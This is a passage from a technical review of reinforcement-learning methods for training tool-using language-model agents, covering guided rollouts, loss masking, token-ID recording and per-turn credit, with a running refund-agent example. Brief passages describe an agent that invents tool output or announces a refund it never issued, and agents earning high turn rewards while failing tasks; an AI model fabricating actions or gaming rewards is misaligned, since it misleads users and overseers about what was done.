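Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, compared DAPO with GRPO on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, giving both methods the same number of attempts. DAPO scored lower than GRPO with the Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion parameters (19.7% against 22.3%) and 4 billion (42.0% against 54.3%), but higher with the 8 billion model (58.7% against 52.0%). Refilling the batch, as DAPO does, therefore isn't a reliable improvement when attempts use most of the resources.

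Resampling also gives more weight to tasks with mixed outcomes. Adding attempts to one group until the first success instead distorts GRPO's baseline, which is the group's average reward. For a task with a true success rate of 2%, the baseline would average about 8% across groups, because groups that stop early have high averages.

Failed attempts can still differ in what they explored. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) scores them by how many new observations each one reached, and turns the scores into advantages. This needs no extra attempts, but it rewards even purposeless exploration. The refund agent could earn a positive advantage by opening every order in the shop, so this signal makes sense only until real successes appear. Comparing attempts that pass through the same intermediate state also gives zero advantage when every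 continuation fails, as *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) points out.

### Starting from a partly solved task

Suppose the refund agent has to find the order, read the policy and issue the refund, and gets each step right 27% of the time. It then completes the whole task about 2% of the time. If the trainer carries out the first two steps, the success rate rises to 27%, and 92% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure.

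Kim and colleagues call their version of this idea Guide Assisted GRPO. The trainer resets the environment, replays the first part of a successful reference trajectory, and puts those actions and observations in the agent's history. The agent then finishes the task without seeing the rest of the reference. A terminal reward of 0 or 1 scores the whole attempt, but the loss covers only the tokens the agent wrote.

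All 16 attempts in a group start from the same point. The researchers tried several ways to move this point between groups:

- The threshold rule moves the start earlier after 12 or more successes and later after no more than one. Otherwise, it stays where it is.
- The uniform rule picks a starting point at random.
- The bandit rule keeps a record of successes and failures at each point and favours points likely to produce both.

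For the bandit rule, the trainer draws a plausible success probability $p$ for each point from its record and computes

$$s(p) = 1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

which is the probability of a group with both outcomes. It usually chooses the earliest point whose score is within 0.1 of the best. One time in ten, it tries a point with the fewest observations.

The agents trained on 100 tasks from BFCL's basic category. The table gives average success rates (%) for complete tasks without assistance. "Other" averages three categories not used in training, such as tasks where a necessary function is missing. Both guided runs began near the end of the task. The threshold run moved between the user's messages, and the bandit run could also stop between individual tool calls.

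| Method | 1.7B, basic | 4B, basic | 8B, basic | 1.7B, other | 4B, other | 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3 | 23.7 | 38.0 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| GRPO | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 15.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Threshold rule | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 14.8 | 34.7 | 46.1 |
| Bandit rule | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 |

Under the same threshold rule, starting attempts near the end worked better than starting them at the beginning, by 1.3 to 4 percentage points. In the basic category, the bandit rule outperformed random starting points by 1.0 point at 1.7B and by 3.3 and 4.7 points at the two larger model sizes. Much of its gain at 1.7B may therefore come from the variety of starting points.

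With an 8B model, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 43% to 23% during GRPO training. With the bandit rule, it fell from 33% to 12%.

The basic category has only 100 evaluation tasks, including 25 validation tasks, with three attempts at each. With so few tasks and no repeated training runs, a single comparison could easily be off by several points. The bandit rule's lead over GRPO at all three sizes is more convincing than any one gap, although the rule was also the best of several guided versions.

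On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing Python, Kim and colleagues tested only the 8B model with the threshold rule. The rule raised success from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test set and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one. Training also took about 21% less GPU time, because replaying a step takes less compute than generating it.

Replay gives the agent a correct history that it might not have produced itself. A refund agent that always begins with the right order gets no practice recovering from a wrong one. Late starts also stop helping once every continuation succeeds, because the rewards within those groups are equal too. The method needs a successful reference trajectory for each task and an environment that can replay it.

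### Guidance that fades

In PACT (Du et al.), the agent makes its attempts without seeing the expert trajectory, which the trainer uses only in the update. An imitation loss on the expert's reasoning and tool calls provides a gradient even when every attempt fails. The trainer also recomputes the importance ratios of the agent's attempts with the expert trajectory in the context.

The imitation weakens during training, covering a shorter and shorter opening part of the expert's reasoning in each turn while its weight on tool calls falls from 0.8 towards 0.2. With the 4-billion-parameter model, fading the imitation of reasoning raised the score on one benchmark from 30.6 to 33.2, while fading the imitation of tool calls added only 0.4 points. Overall, PACT averaged 23.1 and 35.8 at the two model sizes, compared with 21.0 and 32.7 for the best baseline.

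The recomputed ratios are for a model that has been given the solution, which the deployed agent won't have. Du and colleagues therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning on a random 40% of the training tasks. This share is a compromise, since a moderate amount of ordinary reinforcement learning improved results on one benchmark, but too much hurt results on another because fewer tasks received guidance. Continued imitation also restricts the agent once it can find other valid solutions.

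### Splicing a few turns into a failed attempt

A long attempt may fail because of one bad decision, in which case the agent needs less help than a complete expert solution. SPLICE, the method of Hou and colleagues, intervenes only when every attempt in a group fails. It picks one of the failed attempts at random and shows it to a stronger model, along with the checker's feedback. The stronger model chooses a point to return to and writes three options for continuing from there, each a run of turns at most 30% as long as the average attempt.

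The current policy then continues three times from the end of each option. The average reward of those continuations, $\hat{Q}_k$, estimates how useful option $k$ is to this particular agent. The trainer discards options that never lead to success, normalises the remaining values to $\tilde{Q}_k$ as GRPO does with rewards, and gives each option the weight

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(\tilde{Q}_k)}{\sum_l \exp(\tilde{Q}_l)}$$

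The agent imitates only the tokens in the options, in proportion to these weights.

In one example, an agent had to fix an error that occurred when a program saved an empty array. Its patch handled the reported case but not direct calls to a shared function. Each of the three new options had three continuations, of which zero, one and three succeeded, respectively. SPLICE dropped the option that never succeeded and gave the others weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

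The researchers tested SPLICE on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions. The 8B model is Qwen3 after brief training in the tool formats, the 9B model is Qwen3.5, and the stronger model has 122 billion parameters. ReLIFT, one of the comparison methods, requests a complete solution whenever the whole group fails a task. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs after training.

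| Method | 8B, coding | 8B, search | 9B, coding | 9B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| ReLIFT | 19.7 | 23.5 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| SPLICE | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

SPLICE improved on GRPO by 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points. Its lead over SFT followed by GRPO is less certain, because on coding it was 1.3 points for both models, less than two standard errors with three runs each. However, SPLICE needed less computation from the stronger model, which wrote a full trajectory for every task in the SFT runs.

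Trained with SPLICE, the 8B model later solved 18.9% of the coding tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% with GRPO. These were training tasks, so the figures don't measure generalisation.

Cutting the maximum option length from 30% to 10% of an average attempt reduced the 8B model's coding score from 25.7% to 18.2%, probably because the agent still couldn't finish from where the option ended. Raising it to 50% gave a score of 24.3% and used 68% more turns from the stronger model.

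The options are biased towards the stronger model's habits, and three continuations are a noisy test. An option that leads to success 20% of the time would fail all three, and be lost, about half the time. SPLICE can't help if the stronger model finds no useful correction, and it switches off for a task once the agent starts to succeed at it.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher. The agent makes its own attempts, and at every token the trainer compares the agent's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. With the notation of the first section, the loss is

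$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})\big)\right]$$

The agent can therefore learn from an attempt that fails, even if every other attempt fails too.

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, compared this method with GRPO in an artificial world where an agent combines materials to make a target item. They trained their own models from scratch so that they could control each model's training data. One model learned from four good styles of planning, another from four good and four poor styles, and another from four good and eight poor. The table gives the average success rate (%) across short, medium and long tasks after further training on long tasks.

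| Planning styles in the starting data | Before | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good | 79.3 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Four good, four poor | 26.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Four good, eight poor | 15.2 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

Long tasks need at least nine steps. The model with eight poor styles solved none of them before training or after GRPO, while distillation raised its success rate on them to 5.3%. Training it with GRPO on short tasks raised its overall average to 22.6%, but its success rate on long tasks reached only 0.3%.

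GRPO failed completely on long tasks only when it started from the weakest model. When the starting model had seen equal numbers of good and poor planning styles, training on medium tasks raised success on long ones from 0.9% to 8.9% with GRPO and to 10.1% with distillation. GRPO also preserved more variety. After training on long tasks, the same starting model solved 54.7% of all test tasks at least once in eight attempts with GRPO, compared with 46.4% with distillation. When the starting model had seen only good planning, neither method helped.

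The comparison favours distillation because the teacher solved every test task in the training domain. But even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a teacher will help. Men and colleagues also tried an equally successful teacher that had learned different recipes for the same items. On medium tasks in that domain, this teacher lowered the student's success rate from 13.0% to 6.1%, whereas the teacher with matching recipes raised it to 42.2%. A teacher that always searches by email address could similarly harm a refund agent that looks up orders by number.

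Results with ordinary pre-trained models are more modest. Du and colleagues tested a version in which the model acts as its own teacher, with access to the expert trajectory. This version beat GRPO by 1.2 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 4 billion, but scored below their best reinforcement-learning baseline at both sizes. Distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, usually over the same vocabulary as the student's. Option splicing needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a model available only through a commercial service.

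## Recording what the model wrote and what it only read

Each update raises or lowers the probability of specific tokens in a given context. To compute the update, the trainer needs a record of the attempt with the exact tokens, who wrote each one, and what the model had read at that point. Errors in this record are hard to notice because the training program runs normally on the wrong tokens and may still report a falling loss.

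### Tokens that stay in the context but leave the loss

Suppose a refund attempt contains 3,000 tokens after the instruction, of which the model wrote 300 and the tools returned 2,700. All 3,000 must stay in the context. The model issued a 60-dollar refund after reading an order record, for example, so the trainer needs that record to compute the probability of the refund call. But only the 300 tokens the model wrote belong in the loss, because the policy gradient has no terms for the environment's replies.

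Without a loss mask, 90% of the terms in the loss come from text that the policy didn't generate. Training on a successful attempt then makes the model more likely to write that order record itself, and training on a failed one makes it less likely. These updates don't affect what the database will return, but they change weights that the model also uses to make decisions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) warns that a model trained on tool output can learn to invent the output instead of calling the tool. A refund agent that does this might make up an order and then refund it.

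Leaving out clipping, the masked loss for attempt $i$ is

$$L_i(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_k m_{i,k}\left[\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k}) - \beta\, d_{i,k}\right]}{\sum_k m_{i,k}}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the token's contribution to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The mask applies to both terms in the numerator and to the denominator.

Dividing by the full length of the attempt shrinks the update, as the first section showed. This matters mainly because attempts with a larger share of returned tokens shrink more. The attempt above keeps a tenth of its weight, while an attempt that refuses the refund without calling any tool contains no returned tokens and keeps its full weight. If the attempt above is the only success in a group of four, the total push towards it is 1.73 × 0.1, or 0.17, which is less than a third of the 0.58 push away from the refusal. *AT2PO*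 (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective of this form, with a mask in the sum and division by the full length, although its software may divide differently.

Another reason to mask the drift penalty is that the usual estimate compares the two models' probabilities on tokens that the policy sampled, so it doesn't estimate the policy's drift on tokens that came from a tool. Including the tools' tokens can also hide real drift. If the model wrote 300 of the 3,000 tokens and its own text has drifted by 0.1 per token, but its predictions of the tools' text haven't changed, the unmasked average is 0.01.

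In 2025, Jin and colleagues tested masking on their search agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO. It averaged 43.1% on their seven question-answering datasets with masking and 34.3% without, and it scored higher with masking on all seven. They tested only one model with one tool, but the derivation already gives a good reason to expect the result, and masking is now standard.

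A trainer can mask tool replies out of the policy loss and still teach the model to predict them through a separate loss, with the actual reply as the correct answer. This prediction loss has the same sign in every attempt, because the order record is accurate whether or not the refund succeeds. An unmasked policy loss instead multiplies each returned token's term by the attempt's advantage, so a failed attempt trains the model to treat a true record as unlikely. The prediction loss and the masked policy loss can therefore be used together without conflict. The prediction loss probably needs a small weight, though, because a model that gets good at writing order records may write one when it should look one up.

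### Building the mask turn by turn

It is easiest to build the mask correctly while the attempt is running, when the source of each piece of text is still available to the harness. Verma advises against reconstructing it from the finished text. Searching for the markers around the model's messages could go wrong, for example, if a web page contained the same markers.

These markers come from the chat template, a small program that joins separate messages into one text and marks where each begins and who sent it. The marker that opens the model's turn gets a 0 because the template inserts it. The model produces the token that ends its turn, so that token gets a 1, and the model learns when to stop. If the model reaches a length limit and the harness closes the turn, the same token gets a 0.

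For the refund attempt, the record might look like this:

| Segment | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and call to the order tool | 110 | 1 |
| Order record | 900 | 0 |
| Reasoning and call to the policy tool | 80 | 1 |
| Refund policy | 1,700 | 0 |
| Call to the refund tool | 70 | 1 |
| Confirmation from the refund tool | 100 | 0 |
| Final message to the customer | 40 | 1 |

The counts include the end-of-turn token for written segments and the template's markers for returned segments. The instruction and the tool descriptions come before these segments and also get zeros.

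The trainer keeps three lists of equal length: the token IDs (the numbers that represent tokens), the mask, and the log-probabilities from sampling. After each response, it appends the sampled IDs, a mask value of 1 for each, and their log-probabilities. After each tool reply, it appends the new IDs, a mask value of 0 for each, and placeholder log-probabilities. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that builds its records this way. When the system joins two turns, it checks whether the sampled response ends with the end-of-turn token. If not, it adds the token with a mask value of 0, so the model isn't credited for a stop it didn't generate.

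Some inserted text looks as though the model wrote it, such as the first-person sentence about rethinking in Jin and colleagues' search agent. Tokens in such text also need zeros in the loss mask, because the policy did not sample them.

A correct mask can also be applied one position off. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so training software has to align the predictions, tokens and mask. If the mask is shifted, the loss might skip the first token of every tool call and include the first token of the tool's reply.

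The table below includes most of the checks Verma recommends. He wrote them for supervised fine-tuning, but they are just as necessary in reinforcement learning. The last check uses log-probabilities that a reinforcement-learning trainer already stores.

| Check | Likely error if it fails |
|---|---|
| The token list and the mask have the same length | Something re-encoded the text or dropped a segment |
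| The mask contains at least one 1 | The model is training on nothing |
| Tool replies and user messages contain only zeros | The model is learning to write other people's text |
| Tool calls contain only ones | The model gets no signal about how to call tools |
| A person reads one decoded attempt with the written tokens highlighted | The mask is shifted or attached to the wrong segments |
| Before any update, the trainer's probabilities for written tokens are close to the recorded ones | The tokens or their context differ from those at sampling |

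The probabilities in the last check won't agree exactly, because inference and training software round numbers differently. A large gap that always occurs in the same place, such as just after a tool reply, points to an error in the record.

Verma describes a problem that checking the mask for at least one 1 would have caught. Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the labels that TRL, a widely used training library, needs to find the model's messages. If a user turns on TRL's option to compute the loss only on those messages, some versions stop with an error, while others return a mask of all zeros and continue. A short edit to the template fixes the problem.

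### The same text in different tokens

A correct mask can still mark the wrong tokens. Harnesses mostly exchange text with the model, but training requires token IDs, and converting IDs to text and back doesn't always give the same IDs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". On the next turn, the harness sends the whole conversation back as text, and the tokenizer, which converts text to IDs, splits the word into "hav" and "ing".

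If the trainer uses the re-encoded version, it computes the loss on tokens that the model never sampled. This mismatch may not show up in the importance ratio, because a trainer that recomputes the old probabilities for the new tokens gets a ratio of 1 before the first update, just as it would with the sampled tokens.

Two further causes that He and colleagues found can change the text as well as the tokens. A chat template may format a whole conversation differently from its separate parts. Qwen's template, for instance, can remove a marker that opened the model's earlier reasoning. Software that handles tool calls may also parse the model's call and write it out again with different spacing or repaired syntax. If the refund agent leaves a bracket out of a call and the software adds it, a trainer working from the text would reward the agent for a bracket it didn't write.

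Keeping the original token IDs from sampling to training prevents all of these problems. ProRL Agent (Zhang et al.) sends token IDs to the model and receives token IDs with log-probabilities. It reuses the IDs of earlier responses in the next prompt and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool replies.

That approach requires control over how the agent builds its prompts. A finished product such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex is built to send and receive text. Polar and Agent Lightning therefore place a proxy between the harness and the model. The proxy passes text to the harness and records the token IDs of every prompt and response for the trainer. GLM-5's developers use a gateway for the same purpose.

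Training in the unmodified harness can improve a model's performance a great deal when that harness is new to the model. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four coding harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in Codex, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, which the model already handled well.

### Joining separate calls into one sequence

The proxy receives an attempt as a series of calls, and each prompt repeats nearly all of the previous one. Training on every call separately is accurate but wasteful. If each of 30 turns adds the same amount of text, the separate calls contain 15.5 times as many tokens as one continuous sequence. Xu and colleagues found that merging calls cut the number of updates over the same three training steps from 1,185 to 218, and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

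Agent Lightning merges two calls into one training sample only if the second prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the first prompt and response. Otherwise, it starts a new sample. Polar requires only the earlier prompt to match, then replaces the re-encoded copy of the response with the tokens the model sampled.

Replacing the copy restores the right tokens but can put later ones in the wrong context. In the example above, the model wrote its next response after a prompt that contained "hav" and "ing". The stitched sequence contains "h" and "aving" instead, so the trainer computes the probability of that response in a context the model never had. This criticism of AReaL and verl Uni-Agent comes from He and colleagues, who list Polar among the systems that avoid the replacement. But the procedure that Xu and colleagues published has the same weakness.

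The stricter rule divides attempts into more pieces. In Agent Lightning's coding run, only 36% of attempts stayed in one piece, and the average attempt produced 2.41 training samples. Re-encoding causes some of the splits, and a harness can cause others by summarising the history or handing part of the task to a second agent.

A split shouldn't change how much an attempt counts, but it will if the trainer treats each piece as an attempt of its own. Suppose a group contains one success in three pieces and one failure in one piece. Averaging over attempts gives a baseline of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging over pieces gives a baseline of 0.75 and advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The loss has a similar problem, because an average over pieces would count the success three times. He and colleagues prefer to pool all the written tokens of an attempt before averaging over the $N$ attempts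 in the batch:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} m_{i,j,k}\,\ell_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} m_{i,j,k}}$$

Here $j$ runs over the pieces of attempt $i$, and $\ell_{i,j,k}$ is the loss on one token. This extends the masked denominator from one sequence to several.

The paper's experiment only partly supports this preference, and it is weaker support than the argument that an accident of tokenization shouldn't affect an attempt's weight. With advantages computed over pieces and the loss averaged over all tokens in the batch, the coding agent reached a validation score of 35.0%. Computing advantages over attempts lowered the best score to 33.1%, and adding the pooled loss raised it to 38.2%. The test set had about 400 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the paper shows only one run per setting.

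A proxy can also record responses that the agent never used. If a network fault makes the harness repeat a request, the record contains two responses to the same prompt, but the agent continued from only one. Agent Lightning keeps only the latest response. That works for retries, but it would discard useful data if a harness deliberately requested several answers to one prompt.

### How much re-encoding matters

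When Zong and colleagues reproduced Tree-GRPO, a method in which attempts branch like a tree, they found that its public code converted responses to text and later re-encoded the whole conversation. With Qwen3 models, training often collapsed early. After the team kept the sampled token IDs, the size of the gradient became steady, as did the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

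The published comparison covers only Qwen3-4B. Keeping the IDs removed all the differences between the sampled and re-encoded versions at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the damage.

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) isolated the case where the tokens change but the text doesn't. From one checkpoint, they computed an update on a batch of eight attempts exactly as the model had sampled them. They then split selected tokens into two shorter ones with the same text and computed the update again. They also measured how far the update moved when they used a different batch. For a small Qwen2.5 model learning three-digit addition, the table shows how far splitting tokens moved the update, divided by how far changing the batch moved it. It also shows how often they found tokens changing in ordinary re-encoding.

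| Change to the tokens | Share of tokens changed | Movement relative to a new batch |
|---|---|---|
| Split one random token per attempt | About 4% | 0.556 |
| Split the earliest possible token | About 4% | 0.715 |
| Split the latest possible token | About 4% | 0.433 |
| Split random tokens | 10% | 0.730 |
| Split random tokens | About 33% | 0.945 |
| Ordinary re-encoding | At most 0.08% | Not measured |

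Splitting one token in 25 moves the update more than half as far as replacing all the data does. The shifts partly point in the same direction from batch to batch, so larger batches wouldn't fully average them out. Training all the model's weights instead of a small add-on reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

However, this much splitting is artificial. Dong and Qin also decoded and re-encoded ordinary samples from four models on addition and school maths problems. Re-encoding altered up to 5.2% of attempts, but at most 0.08% of tokens in any setting. The lightest splitting they tested changed 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times that maximum.

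The effect of heavy splitting on the finished model is also uncertain. Dong and Qin trained pairs of models on a fixed set of attempts at maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis excluded two pairs and gave a clearer lead of 2.9 points, but they point out that the exclusion rule favoured the original tokens.

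Changed token boundaries alone are therefore unlikely to explain the collapses that Zong and colleagues saw, unless their agent produced unusual tokens far more often than these models did. Changes to the text are a more plausible cause. The audit covered single answers without tool calls, whereas an agent's conversation passes through the template and the tool-call software on every turn. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. For the refund agent, such changes could affect the tokens that name the tool and the amount. Dong and Qin did not measure how much these changes would affect a training update.

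Trainers should still store the token IDs, because doing so takes little space and removes the problem, however large it is. A team whose harness returns only text can re-encode a sample of attempts and count the differences separately for ordinary prose and tool calls.

### When the harness shortens the history

A record can contain every token and still misstate what the model had read. On long tasks, a harness may delete old tool replies or replace the early turns with a summary so that the conversation fits in the model's context. The model then writes its response $a_t$ after a shortened context $c_t$, not after the full history $h_t$. If the trainer joins all the turns into one long sequence, it evaluates the response after $h_t$ instead. The correct and mismatched ratios are

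$$\rho_{\mathrm{correct}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid c_t)}, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{mismatched}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid c_t)}$$

Before the first update, the correct ratio is exactly 1. The mismatched one can be almost anything.

Suppose a summary omits the order's details, so the refund agent sensibly looks the order up again. The token that opens this call had probability 0.6 given the summary, but it has probability 0.05 given the full history, where the order record is still visible. The mismatched ratio therefore starts at 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08. If the attempt succeeds, the update is about a twelfth as strong as it should be, and it wrongly encourages the agent to repeat a lookup when the record is still visible. If the attempt fails, the token has no gradient because the ratio is already below the clipping limit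 of 0.8.

An error in the other direction can be more disruptive. If the agent guesses the right amount after reading a poor summary, the guess might have probability 0.1 given the summary but 0.9 given the full history, which makes the ratio 9. If the attempt later fails, ordinary clipping doesn't limit the update, so training pushes down the probability of a correct amount nine times too strongly.

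A trainer can make these extreme ratios disappear by conditioning the old probabilities on the full history too. The old and new probabilities then use the same context, so the ratio starts at 1. But the policy still didn't sample the response from that context, and the clearest sign of this mismatch is gone.

The remedy is to store the exact prompt for each turn, as token IDs, alongside the response. Proxies do this routinely. When a harness summarises the conversation, the new prompt no longer begins with the old one, so both Polar and Agent Lightning start a new training sample. This uses extra computation, because the trainer may process the same instruction and tool descriptions several times. A method described by He and colleagues reduces this repetition by storing common beginnings once and letting the sequences branch from them, but it needs considerable changes to the training software.

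Storing the prompts also makes it possible to train the summaries. Cursor has Composer 2 write its own summary when the context fills up, then continue from it. An attempt becomes a chain of several generations, and the final reward applies to every token the model wrote in the chain, including the summaries. In the mask, a summary gets ones in the sample where the model writes it and zeros in the next sample, where it is part of the prompt. If a separate model writes the summaries, they always get zeros, so the agent can learn to cope with them but not to improve them.

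The refund agent is more likely to fail if its summary omits the order number, so over many attempts training should discourage such summaries. But in a single attempt, if the agent writes a perfect summary and then refunds the wrong amount, the summary's tokens receive the same negative advantage as the mistaken call.

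## Giving each turn its share of the credit

In the original group of four refund attempts, GRPO's shared advantage penalized attempt 4's correct lookup and policy check along with its announcement of a refund it never issued. To treat these turns differently, a trainer has to estimate how much each one changed the chance of success.

### One failed refund, turn by turn

Suppose the agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at this task, so the average reward $\mu$ is 0.25. Once it has found the right order, its chance of success is 0.6, and if it then reads the policy, the chance rises to 0.8. In the notation of the first section, the turn in which it reads the policy has a $V$ of 0.6 and a $Q$ of 0.8. The attempt fails, so $R$ is 0. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the difference between the result and the average into three parts:

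$$R-\mu = \underbrace{(R-Q)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{(Q-V)}_{\text{the turn's advantage}} + \underbrace{(V-\mu)}_{\text{inherited position}}$$

$$-0.25 = -0.80 + 0.20 + 0.35$$

Reading the policy was a good move, worth 0.20. The agent made it from a good position, which it owed to the earlier lookup. What happened afterwards, including the agent's own false announcement, cost 0.80. The whole-trajectory signal adds all this together and punishes a good turn by 0.25. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign.)

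If the tools always give the same reply to the same call, the chance of success after one turn is the chance before the next. The true advantages of the turns then add up to the same −0.25:

| Turn | Chance before | Chance after | True advantage | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| Read the policy | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Announce a refund without issuing it | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.25 |

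### Why averaging works, and what it costs

The shared signal is wrong for this attempt but right on average. Suppose many attempts reach the point where the agent can see the order. In half of them, the agent reads the policy next. Of these, 80% succeed, with a signal of +0.75, and 20% fail, with a signal of −0.25, so the average signal is +0.55. In the other half, the agent issues a refund immediately. Of these, 40% succeed, and the average signal is +0.15.

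Both averages are positive, but training can't raise the probabilities of both options because the probabilities of all the options must sum to one. Only the difference between the averages matters. The inherited 0.35 is in both, so it cancels, leaving 0.40, the same as the difference between the true advantages, +0.20 and −0.20. Li and colleagues call the inherited amount a bias, which is correct if the aim is to estimate the turn's advantage. In the exact policy gradient, it has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't.

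The drawback is that this signal is noisy. At this point in the example, its square averages 0.36. Of that, 55% comes from chance in later turns, 34% from the position inherited from earlier turns, and 11% from the choice the agent should be learning about, which is whether to read the policy or refund at once.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, calculate how much variance a poor baseline adds. If the size of the gradient is roughly unrelated to the reward, a baseline $b$ adds $(V-b)^2$ to the variance of the signal, where $V$ is the expected reward from the current state. GRPO uses the same $b$ throughout the attempt, while $V$ changes. Suppose the agent has looked up the wrong order and has a 2% chance of recovering. The outcome has a variance of about 0.02, and GRPO's baseline of 0.25 adds 0.053. Using no baseline would add only 0.0004. In a search experiment,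 Jiang and colleagues found that the mismatch between $b$ and $V$ could grow as they allowed the agent more turns.

They also claim that the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the number of turns. That can't happen with a reward of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. Instead, more turns receive the same uncertain score.

### Rewards after each turn

A trainer that can score individual turns doesn't have to infer everything from the final result. Wei and colleagues, who study fine-grained rewards, adapt GRPO to use such scores in a method called MT-GRPO. At each turn except the last, the trainer samples $G$ actions from the same history, scores them, and normalises the scores as GRPO does. This gives a turn advantage $A^I_{i,t}$. It normalises the final rewards separately to get an outcome advantage $A^O_i$, and combines the two:

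$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{l=t}^{T-1} \alpha^{\,l-t} A^I_{i,l} + \alpha^{\,T-t} A^O_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A turn gets credit for the rewards of later turns, which it may have made possible, but not for those of earlier turns. Every token in a turn gets the same advantage.

Sampling $G$ actions from every history produces $G^{T-1}$ attempts. With eight actions and five turns, that is 4,096 attempts at one task. The trainer also needs an environment it can copy at each turn, and all the attempts must have the same number of turns.

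Two-turn tasks need only $G$ ordinary attempts. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question from TriviaQA. They rewarded working search calls and searches that found the answer. MT-GRPO reached 50.1% exact matches, while GRPO with all the rewards merged into one score reached 33.5%. GRPO with only the final reward scored zero, below the untrained model's 4.7%, so that failed run is a poor basis for comparison.

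The merged run is the fairer comparison because it had the same information as MT-GRPO. MT-GRPO's searches were only slightly better, earning 0.393 out of a possible 0.5 against 0.372, so most of its advantage seems to come from better answers. A plausible reason, based on the formula, is that with merged rewards the answer is also credited or blamed for the search before it, whereas in MT-GRPO the last turn's credit depends only on the outcome. The published training curves average ten runs, but the validation scores have no error bars.

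Wei and colleagues also tried treating each turn as a separate training example with its own reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. The resulting agents often earned high turn rewards but did badly on the task. Across seven question-answering datasets, this approach averaged 29.3%, while PPO on whole trajectories with similar turn rewards averaged 44.7%.

### An airline agent that did worse with more feedback

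On longer tasks, a trainer can't run the full set of branches, so it may instead compare ordinary attempts at the same turn number. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) did this with four attempts per task on Tau-Bench. In Tau-Bench's airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules, and has to leave the booking database in the right state.

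Their first set of per-turn rewards looks sensible. A call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1, a lookup 0.3, any other change to the database 0.1, and an error -0.1. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 50 tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, with four trials per task. They report that these tasks don't overlap with the training set.

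| Training | Steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 58.0 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 480 | 54.0 |
| MT-GRPO, outcome only | 60 | 68.0 |
| MT-GRPO, first turn rewards | 187 | 54.0 |
| First turn rewards with a revised advantage formula | 251 | 56.5 |
| Calibrated turn rewards | Not given | 69.5 |

The first turn rewards therefore left the model 14 points behind the outcome-only version of the same method.

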